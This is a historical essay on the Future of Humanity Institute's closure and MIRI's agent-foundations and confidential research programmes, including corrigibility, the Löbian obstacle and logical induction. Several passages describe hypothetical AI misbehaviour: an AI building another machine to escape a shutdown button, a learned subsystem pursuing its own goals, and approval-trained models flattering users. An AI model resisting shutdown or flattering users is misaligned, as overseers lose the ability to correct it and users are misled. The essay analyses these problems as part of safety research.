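FHI did not begin as an AI organization. Its first website, in October 2005, gave its aim as becoming "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". Its original funding, from the technology entrepreneur James Martin, was for three years. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes an early research program that focused mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs or devices that improve thinking, and depended partly on a European Union grant. Sandberg admits that FHI did some less relevant work to pay the bills.

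FHI's most influential product, *Superintelligence*, came about by accident. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its potential, and the chapter on AI grew into the whole book. He circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011. FHI hired its first two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. *Superintelligence* was published in 2014 and became a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it in public, and Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee.

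So MIRI was right in 2013 that FHI could reach people it could not. FHI's work continued MIRI's aim of making influential people take the danger seriously. The hours that MIRI's staff spent on the drafts are good evidence that this work was connected to MIRI, but they don't show that MIRI's withdrawal caused the success, since Bostrom had already been writing for four years when MIRI withdrew.

It is harder to say whether FHI planned its own turn to AI. Bostrom did not intend to write a book about AI, but he did intend to follow the argument wherever it led. In a progress report of April 2006, he called FHI's research agenda "opportunistic", meaning that it would pick whatever questions it could most usefully analyze. This is close to what Mintzberg and Waters called a deliberately emergent strategy. Sandberg goes further and says that FHI typically developed a neglected topic until work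 on it could continue elsewhere, then moved on. He wrote this after that work had left FHI, so his account may make the process seem more orderly than it was.

Several did leave. Allan Dafoe started an AI governance program at FHI in 2017, which grew into the institute's largest team and became independent in 2021 as the Centre for the Governance of AI. CSER was founded separately, but its first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, came from FHI's administration. Individual researchers also took the work elsewhere. Jan Leike later helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models on people's judgments of their answers. He went on to lead alignment work at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. FHI's employment terms probably encouraged people to leave, since it hired on contracts of two or three years and, by Sandberg's rough estimate, offered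 an extension to about 30 percent of the people it hired.

### Why Oxford closed FHI

FHI was at its richest in the years before its decline. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) announced a donation of up to £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The donors firmly committed £6 million of this and earmarked further money for recruiting staff. The grant therefore depended on the Faculty, which employed FHI's researchers. According to Sandberg, much of the money went unspent because the Faculty had limited capacity for hiring and then imposed a hiring freeze.

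In FHI's account, Sandberg blames bureaucracy, describing a "gradual suffocation" by the Faculty, whose rigid rules and slow decisions did not suit a fast-moving institute. FHI staff once had to read and write 308 emails before they could use a small grant that both the funder and the university had already approved. Researchers left during the freeze, and in late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts.

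Oxford has said little about why it closed FHI. It told Ough that it regularly considers how best to organize its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. In *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, an article in the student newspaper Cherwell, the university called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers, but gave no reason. The fullest explanation comes secondhand from Bostrom, who said the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI.

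Bostrom's critics could instead attribute the closure to a racist email he wrote in 1996. He published an apology for it in January 2023, and the university suspended him while it investigated. In August it concluded that he did not hold racist views. Bostrom says the university told him that the affair played no part in the closure. The affair cannot explain the hiring freeze, which began more than two years before the email came to light, but it left FHI without its director for months when the institute badly needed one.

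FHI was partly to blame, as several of its own people accept. In a section on failures in his final report, Sandberg says that FHI put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how its messages would be received. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its program for young researchers, criticized Bostrom in his 2021 resignation letter for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university.

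Ough points out that another institute concerned with humanity's long-term future, the Global Priorities Institute, survived under the same Faculty. Its research was more conventional, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the Faculty's rules alone were not enough to make an institute close. Dafoe's group had escaped those rules by leaving the university. FHI's senior staff discussed leaving too, as well as moving to the physics department, but they valued the Oxford name. Bostrom later said he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

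### LessWrong becomes the field's forum

The April 2013 announcement does not mention LessWrong, though LessWrong has probably mattered more to the field since then than the Summit has. The institute had wanted the forum to be "a resource for Singularity Institute", mainly for finding supporters. It also hoped that users would solve problems together, as they had already done in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. In 2012 Muehlhauser could point to Vladimir Slepnev, a research associate who was turning such work into a paper.

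Discussion of the whole field eventually moved to LessWrong. CFAR explained its change of mission there in 2016 and its revival in 2025, and when Wei Dai attacked MIRI's old plan to build a Friendly AI, former insiders and outside researchers argued with him there. The discussion probably moved partly because it had nowhere else to go. MIRI observed in 2013 that strategy research seldom got much attention from academics, because it crossed disciplines, was necessarily speculative and rested on assumptions that other researchers did not share. LessWrong's readers had absorbed those assumptions from the Sequences, so the site was a natural place to publish such research.

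If Salamon is right, this had the drawback of narrowing the community. She remembers the people who commented on Overcoming Bias and went to its meetups between 2007 and 2011 as a broad group, and thinks the later LessWrong and CFAR communities became more of a "school of thought".

MIRI planned a place to recruit people and work on problems together, and the place served both purposes. It also became a forum for the whole field, run by somebody else, where MIRI's own strategy was one subject of debate among many. MIRI had not planned this. It developed from the habits of the people who wrote there, many of whom never worked for MIRI.

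## How was agent-foundations research meant to make the first AGI safe, and what did it achieve?

After MIRI handed over its training and its conference, only research remained, and in 2013 it decided that most of this research should be mathematics. Since 2016 it has called the work agent foundations, the study of what it means, mathematically, for a system to reason, make decisions and pursue goals. MIRI hoped that people who understood this could design an AGI whose behavior they had good reason to trust.

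### The plan

MIRI's documents from 2013 and 2014 imply a plan with four steps:

1. Restate philosophical confusions about intelligent agents as precise mathematical problems.
2. Solve those problems in an idealized form, ignoring the limits of real computers where necessary.
3. Design practical methods that approximate the ideal solutions.
4. Have the builders of the first AGI use these methods from the start, so that they know why their system will behave as they intend.

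MIRI first had to restate many of its research questions because they were too vague to work on. Its 2013 strategy post separated "philosophy problems", which nobody could yet state clearly, from clearly stated "math problems". How to extrapolate human values was still a philosophy problem. MIRI hoped to turn all such problems into math problems in time. There were precedents, such as Claude Shannon's 1948 work, which turned the loose idea of information into a measurable quantity.

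The ideal solutions did not have to be practical. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), MIRI's technical research agenda, compared them with Shannon's 1950 description of how a machine could play chess by searching the tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers who understand the ideal know what their shortcuts should approximate. Before anyone had this idea, even someone as clever as Edgar Allan Poe could go badly wrong. He argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to develop a similar theoretical understanding of general intelligence.

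They did not think testing could replace theory. In one experiment they cite, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this trick in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant. An AGI could find much stranger tricks after its makers had finished testing it.

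According to Open Philanthropy's transcript of the October 2013 strategy meeting, Muehlhauser compared the AGI he wanted to autopilot software, whose engineers choose a design that lets them guarantee certain things about it. But he thought the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". The plan therefore required careful builders to finish before anyone who took the fast route. Soares and Fallenstein recognized that practical methods might produce a superintelligence before the theory was ready, so they proposed starting on the theory as early as possible.

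MIRI's reasons for choosing mathematics in 2013 were largely practical. Besides the shortage of good strategy researchers, MIRI cited its own advantage in the theory of Friendly AI, which Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop. Mathematicians could also be interested in a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's fears. Within hours of posting one draft result, MIRI had comments from several mathematicians, including the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers. Muehlhauser told the October meeting that technical work attracted stronger thinkers than strategy did, and that nobody else was going to do it. These reasons suggest that mathematics would be relatively easy to staff and publish, but not that a lack of mathematics was what would make an AGI dangerous.

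MIRI tried to find its mathematicians through workshops. According to its *2013 in Review*, it held five that year, attended by 35 researchers, nearly all under 30. Fifteen had a PhD, nine of these in mathematics. Muehlhauser judged that MIRI had published about as much progress on Friendly AI in 2013 as in all earlier years combined. But the workshops led to less independent work than he had hoped, and the leading researchers he approached often complained that MIRI's work was not formal or clear enough.

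### The problems in the 2014 agenda

Soares had prepared for his first workshop by studying textbooks from MIRI's list of recommended courses. A year later, he and Benja Fallenstein set out six topics:

| Topic | Main question |
|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How should a system learn about a world that contains the system itself? |
| Decision theory | How should a system work out what would happen if it took an action that it will not in fact take? |
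| Logical uncertainty | How should a system judge the probability of a mathematical claim that it has not had time to check? |
| Vingean reflection | How can a system trust a successor that is more intelligent than itself? |
| Error tolerance | How can people build a system that lets them correct their mistakes in designing it? |
| Value learning | How can a system learn what its operators want? |

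Each topic had a supporting paper, according to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

The prisoner's dilemma shows why decision theory was on the list. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are identical copies of one program. Under standard causal reasoning, each copy treats the other's choice as fixed and defects, even though the two will always make the same choice. To correct this, a theory has to define what counts as a copy. Soares and Fallenstein asked about an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, and about one that matches the player's choice only 98 percent of the time.

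Error tolerance is also called corrigibility. One toy version of the problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, but has no reason to press the button itself or to stop people from pressing it. Yudkowsky put a similar problem to Steinhardt in 2013. Steinhardt suggested a program that always halts when it reads a one from its input. Yudkowsky replied that this was a property of the machine the AI ran on, and that the AI would build itself another machine as soon as it could. He wanted an agent that could put its hand in front of the button but would not, even though being shut down would stop it from reaching its goal.

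The agenda was selective. In a revised version, Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, gave four criteria for choosing a problem:

- Researchers could make progress on it immediately.
- Few other people were working on it.
- It would help with building aligned systems in particular, rather than intelligent systems in general.
- People could not safely leave it to AI.

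Corrigibility is the clearest case of a problem that people cannot leave to AI, because they cannot trust a system with reasons to deceive them to design a correctable one. The criterion is less convincing for the purely mathematical problems. A computer can check a formal proof whatever the motives of the AI that wrote it, so people can safely delegate the proving, but they cannot as easily delegate judging whether a definition captures what they care about. Soares and Fallenstein similarly warned against delegating a task before understanding exactly what it is.

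The original agenda has a section headed "What If This Work is Irrelevant?" It says that anyone who works in advance takes this risk, and that starting early is wiser than trying to produce all the theory at the last minute. This addresses the objection that the work was premature, but not the objection that other safety research might be more useful. The revised version has no section with that heading, and it makes a weaker claim. The original says it is crucial that "the theory" come before the application, while the revision says this only of "certain theoretical insights".

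### The Löbian obstacle

MIRI expected that people would build an AI, which would then build a better one, and so on. Each AI in this chain has to judge whether its successor will pursue the same goals. It can't work out everything the successor will do, because a successor it could predict that completely would not be any smarter. Soares and Fallenstein call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The AI must therefore trust its successor on general grounds. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* describes agents that keep creating similar or slightly better versions of themselves as "tiling".

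A very cautious AI might act only when it has proved that the action is safe. It would write its proofs in a fixed formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If it planned to build a successor with the same rule and the same axioms, it might reason: "My successor will do X only if it has proved that X is safe. Whatever these axioms prove is true. So if my successor does X, X is safe."

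The trouble is with the claim that whatever the axioms prove is true. Let P be any statement, and let □P mean "the axioms prove P". Trusting a proof of P then means accepting □P → P, that if the axioms prove P, then P is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem about such statements:

**If the axioms prove □P → P, then the axioms prove P.**

A proof runs as follows:

1. By a method that Kurt Gödel invented for making sentences refer to themselves, construct a sentence L that is provably equivalent to "if the axioms prove L, then P". In symbols, L ↔ (□L → P).
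2. Suppose that the axioms prove L. Then they prove □L → P. They also prove □L, since they can verify that a given proof exists. So they prove P. The axioms are strong enough to reproduce this argument, which gives □L → □P.
3. By assumption, the axioms prove □P → P. Combining this with □L → □P gives □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so the axioms have now proved L. It follows that they also prove □L.
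5. From □L and □L → P, the axioms prove P.

The axioms can therefore prove "if P is provable from these axioms, then P is true" only when they already prove P. So the cautious AI can trust its successor's proof that X is safe only if it can prove for itself that X is safe. It would have to check every action its successor might take, which the Vingean principle rules out. As a result, the AI cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. For the same reason, it can't rely on proofs that it will find later.

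Giving each successor weaker axioms avoids the theorem. For example, an AI that uses arithmetic plus an axiom stating that everything arithmetic proves is true can trust a successor that uses plain arithmetic. But if the first AI starts with ten such axioms, each added on top of the last, the chain ends after about ten generations, and each AI is a weaker reasoner than its parent in this respect. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an "infinite waterfall", an endless sequence of systems in which each can trust the next. Fallenstein's approach, known as parametric polymorphism, let every generation use the same axioms, which contain an unspecified number that goes down by one each time an AI trusts a successor.

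Other researchers stopped requiring certainty. At a four-person MIRI workshop in November 2012, they worked out a logic in which a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, as long as its information about those probabilities is not perfectly precise. Yudkowsky thought this was the kind of approach that might get around the obstacle. But Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of the difficulties reappeared in the early probabilistic logics, so adding probabilities was not enough by itself.

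Löb's theorem could also help programs cooperate. Patrick LaVictoire and others studied programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. One such program cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, so a defector cannot exploit it. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other, even though each copy's choice depends on the other's. Let P be the statement that they cooperate. If the axioms prove P, each copy will find the proof and cooperate, so P is true. The axioms can prove this implication, □P → P. By Löb's theorem, they therefore prove P, and the two copies cooperate.

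Yudkowsky did not think the Löbian obstacle, one of the programme's best-known problems, was a major obstacle to building a safe AI. At the October meeting, he said that the eventual theory might never run into it. The problem was mainly a way to get people started. He valued it because it was a clearly stated problem about self-reference that outsiders could work on, and he had found very few of those. Steinhardt had heard him say this several times but had thought he meant that it was a minor obstacle, not that it might be no obstacle at all.

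### Logical induction and embedded agency

MIRI made more progress on logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it can't represent uncertainty about consequences the reasoner hasn't worked out. In an example from the 2014 agenda, someone knows exactly how a complicated machine works but not which of its two chutes a ball will come out of, because figuring that out would take too long.

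In July 2016, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) promised news of "a major breakthrough in logical uncertainty". The result appeared in *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors, which describes an imaginary market in mathematical claims. A share in a claim pays one dollar if the claim is true, so a price of 30 cents amounts to a probability of 30 percent. The traders are computer programs that work within a reasonable time limit. The prices count as a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

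Garrabrant and his co-authors proved that an algorithm can set prices that meet this condition, and that several properties of good reasoning follow from it:

- In the long run, the prices settle into a consistent set of probabilities.
- The prices reflect patterns in mathematics before anyone proves them. If no trader can find a pattern in the distant digits of π, the price of the claim that a particular digit is 7 approaches ten cents.
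- The algorithm comes to trust its own future probabilities, and to expect that its axioms will not produce a contradiction within any given number of steps.

Löb's theorem does not rule out this kind of self-trust, because the algorithm assigns its future judgments a high probability instead of proving them correct. The result is an advance on a question that logicians had studied since at least the 1950s, but the algorithm is much too slow to serve as a design for an AI. Its guarantees also hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, so they are not enough for designers who fear that their first mistake will be fatal.

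*Embedded Agency* (2018), by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, reorganized the problems without solving any of them. Textbook theories treat an agent like someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game and affects it only through the controls. A real AI is part of the world it reasons about. It is smaller than that world, is made of the same material, and can change itself or be damaged. Demski and Garrabrant traced most of the 2014 problems to this difference and sorted them into four groups.

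Decision theory remained its own group. World-models and logical uncertainty were combined, since both concern how an agent can understand a world too large to fit inside it. "Robust delegation" covered trust in successors, corrigibility and value learning, which all involve handing power to an agent that may be more intelligent. The fourth group, "subsystem alignment", had not been a separate topic in 2014. It covers the danger that one part of an agent will pursue its own goals, for instance because a search for good solutions has produced a part that is itself searching for something else. This danger has turned out to matter for machine learning, where developers search for a network that performs well but don't choose what goes on inside it.

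### The objections of October 2013

Steinhardt and Amodei had doubted the plan before MIRI published its agenda. Steinhardt was not convinced that designers had to build safety in from the beginning. He thought that the more technical safety research people did, the later in development they could add the results. Building safety in from the start would, in his view, need less research but much more outreach.

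Yudkowsky replied that a safe design would leave many places where engineers could use whatever worked, but that nobody could add safety to a finished system. He worried more about wrong goals than wrong beliefs. If an AI believes that things fall upward, its predictions fail, and the parts of the system that work correctly can detect the error. No failed prediction reveals the error when a tenth of its goals are wrong.

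Yudkowsky did not expect testing to find such errors. For example, a weak AI whose goal is to produce smiling faces can do so only by making people happy, so it passes 10,000 tests. Once it becomes powerful, it covers the world in pictures of smiling faces. According to MIRI's summary of the meeting, Steinhardt and Amodei found this kind of failure implausible because they thought such a brittle system would break down long before it became dangerous. Amodei also suspected that safety and competence went together. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI has to work to be safe, but said that it could work without being safe.

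Developers now do roughly what Steinhardt described. They train a large neural network to predict text, then do much of the work of making it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This has worked far better than Yudkowsky's reply would suggest, though not reliably. The disagreement remains unsettled because Yudkowsky was talking about systems that are much more capable than people, can rewrite themselves, and make plans nobody can check.

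The two sides also disagreed about whether an AI would pick up human values while learning about the world. Steinhardt expected it to form a concept of what people want in order to predict them, although nothing would connect this concept to its actions. Yudkowsky thought the natural concept would be whatever people agree to, including things they were fooled into agreeing to. Language models have since learned enough about human values from text to discuss hard moral cases sensibly, which is consistent with Steinhardt's argument. Models trained on people's approval also tend to flatter their users, the kind of error Yudkowsky expected.

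Amodei asked whether it would be unsafe to give a Friendly AI a visual system as good as a human's if Google had built it using statistical methods that nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky was mostly happy to include such a system, provided that it only formed beliefs about what it saw. He was nervous about learned components that chose actions, and much more so about ones that controlled how the AI changed itself. Their views were therefore closer than Amodei had expected. But the distinction between forming beliefs and choosing actions has since been hard to apply, because in a language model the same network holds the knowledge and chooses the output.

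Yudkowsky was most wrong about systems that answer questions. Steinhardt and Amodei thought it fairly plausible that people would build a program that understood English questions and answered them. Yudkowsky said that one without goals might be possible, but would take about 50 years longer than a Friendly AI. Companies now sell programs that answer questions in fluent English. He could object that these programs are not really free of goals, especially since developers have turned many of them into agents. Even so, he expected very capable question-answering to come decades after Friendly AI, which nobody has built. Steinhardt was also wrong about how such a program would work. He imagined it would translate each question into logic and look up the answer in a database.

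In the same conversation, Yudkowsky said of neural networks that "they lost, right?" Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky believed the field was moving toward methods with theoretical justifications and transparent internals, but over the next decade it moved toward larger networks that their makers understood poorly. He had also argued that AI developers look first for whatever works and only later try to understand it, which describes that decade well and supports his position better than his view of neural networks did. He and Amodei agreed that much depended on how hard it would be to make an AI's reasoning transparent. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI proved easier than he expected, transparency would be the reason.

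Steinhardt also doubted whether mathematicians had the best skills for the problem. Yudkowsky thought the rarer skill was attacking one's own ideas, as computer security experts learn to do, and he found almost nobody who did this with theories of Friendly AI. Karnofsky answered that self-criticism was normal in any established field, and that academics would apply it here once they took the subject seriously. *Logical Induction* shows that the mathematicians MIRI found were well suited to the problems it gave them, but it doesn't show that these were the right problems, which is what Steinhardt doubted.

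Amodei and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to interest academics. Amodei thought that describing a problem in ordinary English would be enough, because researchers could formalize it themselves. Yudkowsky expected that MIRI would have to do 50 to 80 percent of the work before others could take over. The complaints in MIRI's review of 2013 support Yudkowsky, at least for the people MIRI was approaching. But in 2016 Amodei, Steinhardt and four others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which explains its problems mostly in plain English, with a cleaning robot as the running example. Many machine learning researchers took it up, so Amodei was right about the people who were building the systems.

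### Useful results from a route that nobody took

In 2016, MIRI announced that it would spend about half of its research time on a new machine learning agenda, which covered eight areas of research on keeping learning systems aligned as they become more intelligent and autonomous. The rest would stay with the 2014 agenda, which it renamed "agent foundations" to tell the two apart. In 2017, it moved much of its effort to a separate, confidential programme. It started to reduce its alignment research in late 2020. At the end of 2024, MIRI wrote that alignment research, its own and other people's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". It still supported some of this work, but had shifted its focus to policymakers and the public.

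The explanation is partly that progress was slow and partly that the plan assumed the builders of an AGI would design its reasoning, and could therefore choose a good theory of reasoning for it. The leading companies instead train neural networks and study the resulting systems. A network has no obvious place where an engineer could install a decision theory or a rule for trusting successors. Even if all six problems had been solved, researchers would still have needed a way to apply the solutions to neural networks, and the 2014 agenda did not provide one.

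Yudkowsky had given Steinhardt a rough ranking of the ways he might be wrong. He thought the Löbian obstacle would probably prove irrelevant. He thought it less likely, but possible, that self-modification was the wrong way to approach AI. He would be astonished if the intelligence explosion turned out to be the wrong thing to worry about. The obstacle has so far been irrelevant in practice, since nobody has built a powerful AI that acts only on proofs. This is only weak evidence against his wider view, because he had said the obstacle would probably be irrelevant. It is stronger evidence against a plan to reach a safe design by working on such problems.

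Researchers have nevertheless used the work, mostly for its questions and concepts. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, took up the shutdown problem. It showed that a robot can have a reason to let a person switch it off if it is unsure what the person wants and thinks the person knows better. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, applied the worry about subsystems to machine learning. It popularized the term "inner alignment" for making sure that a trained system pursues the goal it was trained on. Academic philosophers have also discussed MIRI's decision theory.

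Corrigibility and the alignment of subsystems were the topics that spread furthest, and they were also the ones that machine learning researchers could recognize in their own systems. *Logical Induction* remains the programme's strongest theorem, but its main users have been other agent-foundations researchers. It has value as mathematics whether or not anyone uses it to build an AI, though nobody has yet developed the practical safety methods that were supposed to follow from the ideal solution.

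Demski, who had attended one of the 2013 workshops, was still working on tiling in 2025. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studied agents that choose the action with the best expected result instead of waiting for a proof. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he had not shown that such agents would preserve their properties from one version to the next. The paper sketched basic results of this kind for several variants of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning which situation it is in.

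These results depend on strong assumptions, including one about how well the agent knows which action its future self will judge best. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned set of notes from Daily Alignment, examines what happens when this knowledge is imperfect. By its calculation, any error carries over to the final result without growing. The agent will still tile reliably only if the error shrinks toward zero as the agent learns, which the notes do not show.

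Even sympathetic readers disagree about how much of this an AI would need. One reader, commenting on *Seeking collaborators*, an appeal for help with tiling research, thought the Löbian obstacle mattered for an AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence. But the reader was more excited about systems that keep the top level of their learning algorithm fixed. These could still become very powerful, and it might be easier to show that they would keep the properties their designers wanted.

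## What was MIRI's confidential research programme of 2017 to 2020, and why was it given up?

Between 2017 and 2020, MIRI said little in public about its largest research effort. It was trying to find a way to build capable AI that did not depend on training neural networks and that people could understand well enough to align.

### Why MIRI changed course in 2017

In August 2016, MIRI still planned to continue its work on agent foundations and start its machine learning agenda. By the following spring, its senior staff expected AGI sooner than they had before. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives some of their reasons. AI was attracting more money and talent, and leading groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI had made AGI their stated goal. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had also surpassed the best human players. MIRI was struck by how few obstacles existing methods had met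 on the way to superhuman play, without what it considered a great new idea. This suggested that other abilities might also need fewer new ideas than MIRI had supposed.

MIRI's researchers had become only moderately more confident that somebody would build AGI by 2035. They had no agreed forecast, and their combined estimate was still a medium-to-high probability that nobody would.

MIRI also concluded that an early AGI would probably have more in common with the machine learning systems of the day than MIRI had expected, but it put its main new effort into an alternative to those systems. A year later, in *2018 Update*, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, argued that an AGI built on current principles would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made great progress in making such systems robust (Soares 2018). This reasoning is coherent, but the plan required someone to finish the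 alternative and get AGI developers to use it, in less time than MIRI had previously thought it had.

The programme had other causes besides shorter timelines. Benya Fallenstein had begun a predecessor of the work around 2015, and Soares was considering related approaches that year. MIRI could also now afford the work, since contributions rose from $2.3 million in 2016 to $5.8 million in 2017, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician, but Soares thought that good engineers from many backgrounds could speed up the new research.

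### An alternative to gradient descent

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent. A program measures how badly a network does on some examples, adjusts each of the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Soares feared that this could produce a system with goals of its own, much as evolution selected for spreading genes and produced people who use birth control.

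MIRI published three themes of the new research:

- **New foundations for optimization.** Optimization here means searching for whatever scores best by some measure. MIRI wanted a method that was as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent by design. It did not expect to match gradient descent for speed or convenience.
- **Transparent cognition.** People can read the handwritten rules of older AI programs, but those programs could do little. MIRI hoped to find parts of thinking that people could follow as thinking, without going back to handwritten rules.
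- **Software experiments.** MIRI wanted to test alignment problems in software that were deeper than any that researchers had tested this way before.

The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematically minded programmers. They often thought about it in terms of type theory, a branch of logic that lets a computer reject a program whose parts do not fit together. Among other things, Soares hoped the work would help clarify whether there is a loophole-free way to limit how much optimization happens inside an optimizer.

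He called the purpose of this work "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. For example, at ten he was confused about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, but by twenty he had learned better concepts from mathematicians that resolved the confusion. He valued logical induction because it also reduced confusion, rather than for any practical use.

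By this standard the research could succeed without producing a useful program, and Soares said it would not be sorting pictures of cats anytime soon. He admitted that for the time being the case for its progress rested mostly on abstract arguments rather than demonstrations. This made it hard for anyone, including the researchers, to notice if the work was going badly.

*On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger 2018) linked to Soares's update on LessWrong, where readers raised some technical doubts. Charlie Steiner thought that any system able to recognize cats would have to be very complicated, whatever it was made of, and that at best one might arrange the complexity in reusable pieces small enough for a person to understand. John Maxwell suspected that MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimization" both for finding the highest or lowest value of a function and for an agent's efforts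 to change the world to its liking, which he thought had little in common. MIRI had published too few details for either reader to check whether his objection applied.

### Why MIRI kept the results to itself

In its 2017 strategy, MIRI planned to keep the exploratory work private at least until late that year, then reconsider. By November 2018, it had made privacy a general policy, which it called "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless someone specifically decided to release them, usually because publication would help safety in a particular way.

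Soares worried that a good theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He thought MIRI should publish its ideas widely if they were like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. This makes errors easier to control but does not make computers faster. But the ideas might instead resemble probability theory, which cannot recognize a cat by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of idea it would find, and if it published an idea before it could tell, it could not take the idea back.

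This argument is strongest if AGI is a long way off, because other people then have time to turn an insight into more capable systems. Soares acknowledged this, but replied that MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines and that he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon. The belief that AGI might come soon had helped to start the programme, but it also weakened one of the reasons for keeping the research secret.

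His other reasons were about speed. Researchers who worried about the consequences of an idea tended to avoid pursuing it, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders also took time and, he thought, helped them little. He compared MIRI's research at the time to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which were far less useful to other scientists than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later drew from them.

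Soares expected confidentiality to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge recruits, get scientific feedback and raise money, and researchers elsewhere would miss ideas that could have helped them. On LessWrong, Ben Pace called the policy sensible for an institute that cared only about research progress, but very bad for building a field. Donald Hobson pointed out that future researchers were probably learning the subject from MIRI's publications. A doctoral student posting as TurnTrout feared spending his dissertation rediscovering what MIRI already knew, though he thought the policy might still be right.

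The confidentiality policy soon cost MIRI donations. MIRI reported in *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* that several donors either disagreed with the policy or felt they had too little information to compare MIRI with other charities. A fall in cryptocurrency prices may also have discouraged donors. But MIRI did not run short of money, because large funders, above all Open Philanthropy, covered most of its needs in 2020. The loss of outside criticism was probably more serious. People who share the same assumptions can miss a flaw in a theory for years, and a small institute that had stopped explaining its work to outsiders had fewer chances to learn of such flaws.

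### Ten researchers and a growing budget

MIRI (2017) announced that it wanted to add about ten people to its research team within two years, most of them software engineers. With that growth, it expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. It reached the 2019 figure in 2018 and kept growing.

| Year | MIRI's forecast in December 2017 | MIRI's forecast just before the year | Spending in tax filings |
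|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $2.8 million | $2.8 million | $3.66 million |
| 2019 | $3.5 million | $4.4–5.5 million | $6.05 million |
| 2020 | None | $6.4–7.4 million | $7.72 million |

Hiring was slow at first. MIRI (2018) reported in November that it had gained only two research staff, although it had already spent much more than planned. Some of the extra money went on recruitment. That year MIRI held eight all-expenses-paid workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, which had led to one full-time research hire and about ten promising candidates. It also ran a larger internship programme, raised some salaries and began paying competitive rates for senior engineers. In 2019 Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer, earned about $429,000, while Yudkowsky and Soares each earned less than $150,000.

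A year later, MIRI had nearly met its hiring target. MIRI (2019) reported eight additional research staff and expected a ninth in February 2020, for a research team of 20. It wanted about ten more by the end of 2021. However, MIRI spent over 70 percent more in 2019 than it had originally forecast for a team of roughly 20.

For 2020, MIRI (2020) expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million. It attributed most of the excess over its central estimate of $6.8 million to moving staff and other precautions during the COVID-19 pandemic. The final total in the tax filing is somewhat higher. All these figures cover the whole institute, including agent foundations and administration, and MIRI has not published the cost of the confidential programme alone.

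### "Largely failed"

MIRI's public reports gave little warning that it would give up the programme. Its tax filing for 2018, reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, describes progress on all its research as "steady and significant" and in line with high expectations. MIRI signed that filing in November 2019. The next month, Soares reported that progress during 2019 had been slower than expected. He felt less confused every week, but was disappointed at how long this had taken and how few exciting results it had produced. He still expected such results "reasonably soon".

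In December 2020 he wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was unsure which of three causes was to blame:

1. MIRI had carried out the research badly.
2. The problem was too hard.
3. The underlying theory was wrong.

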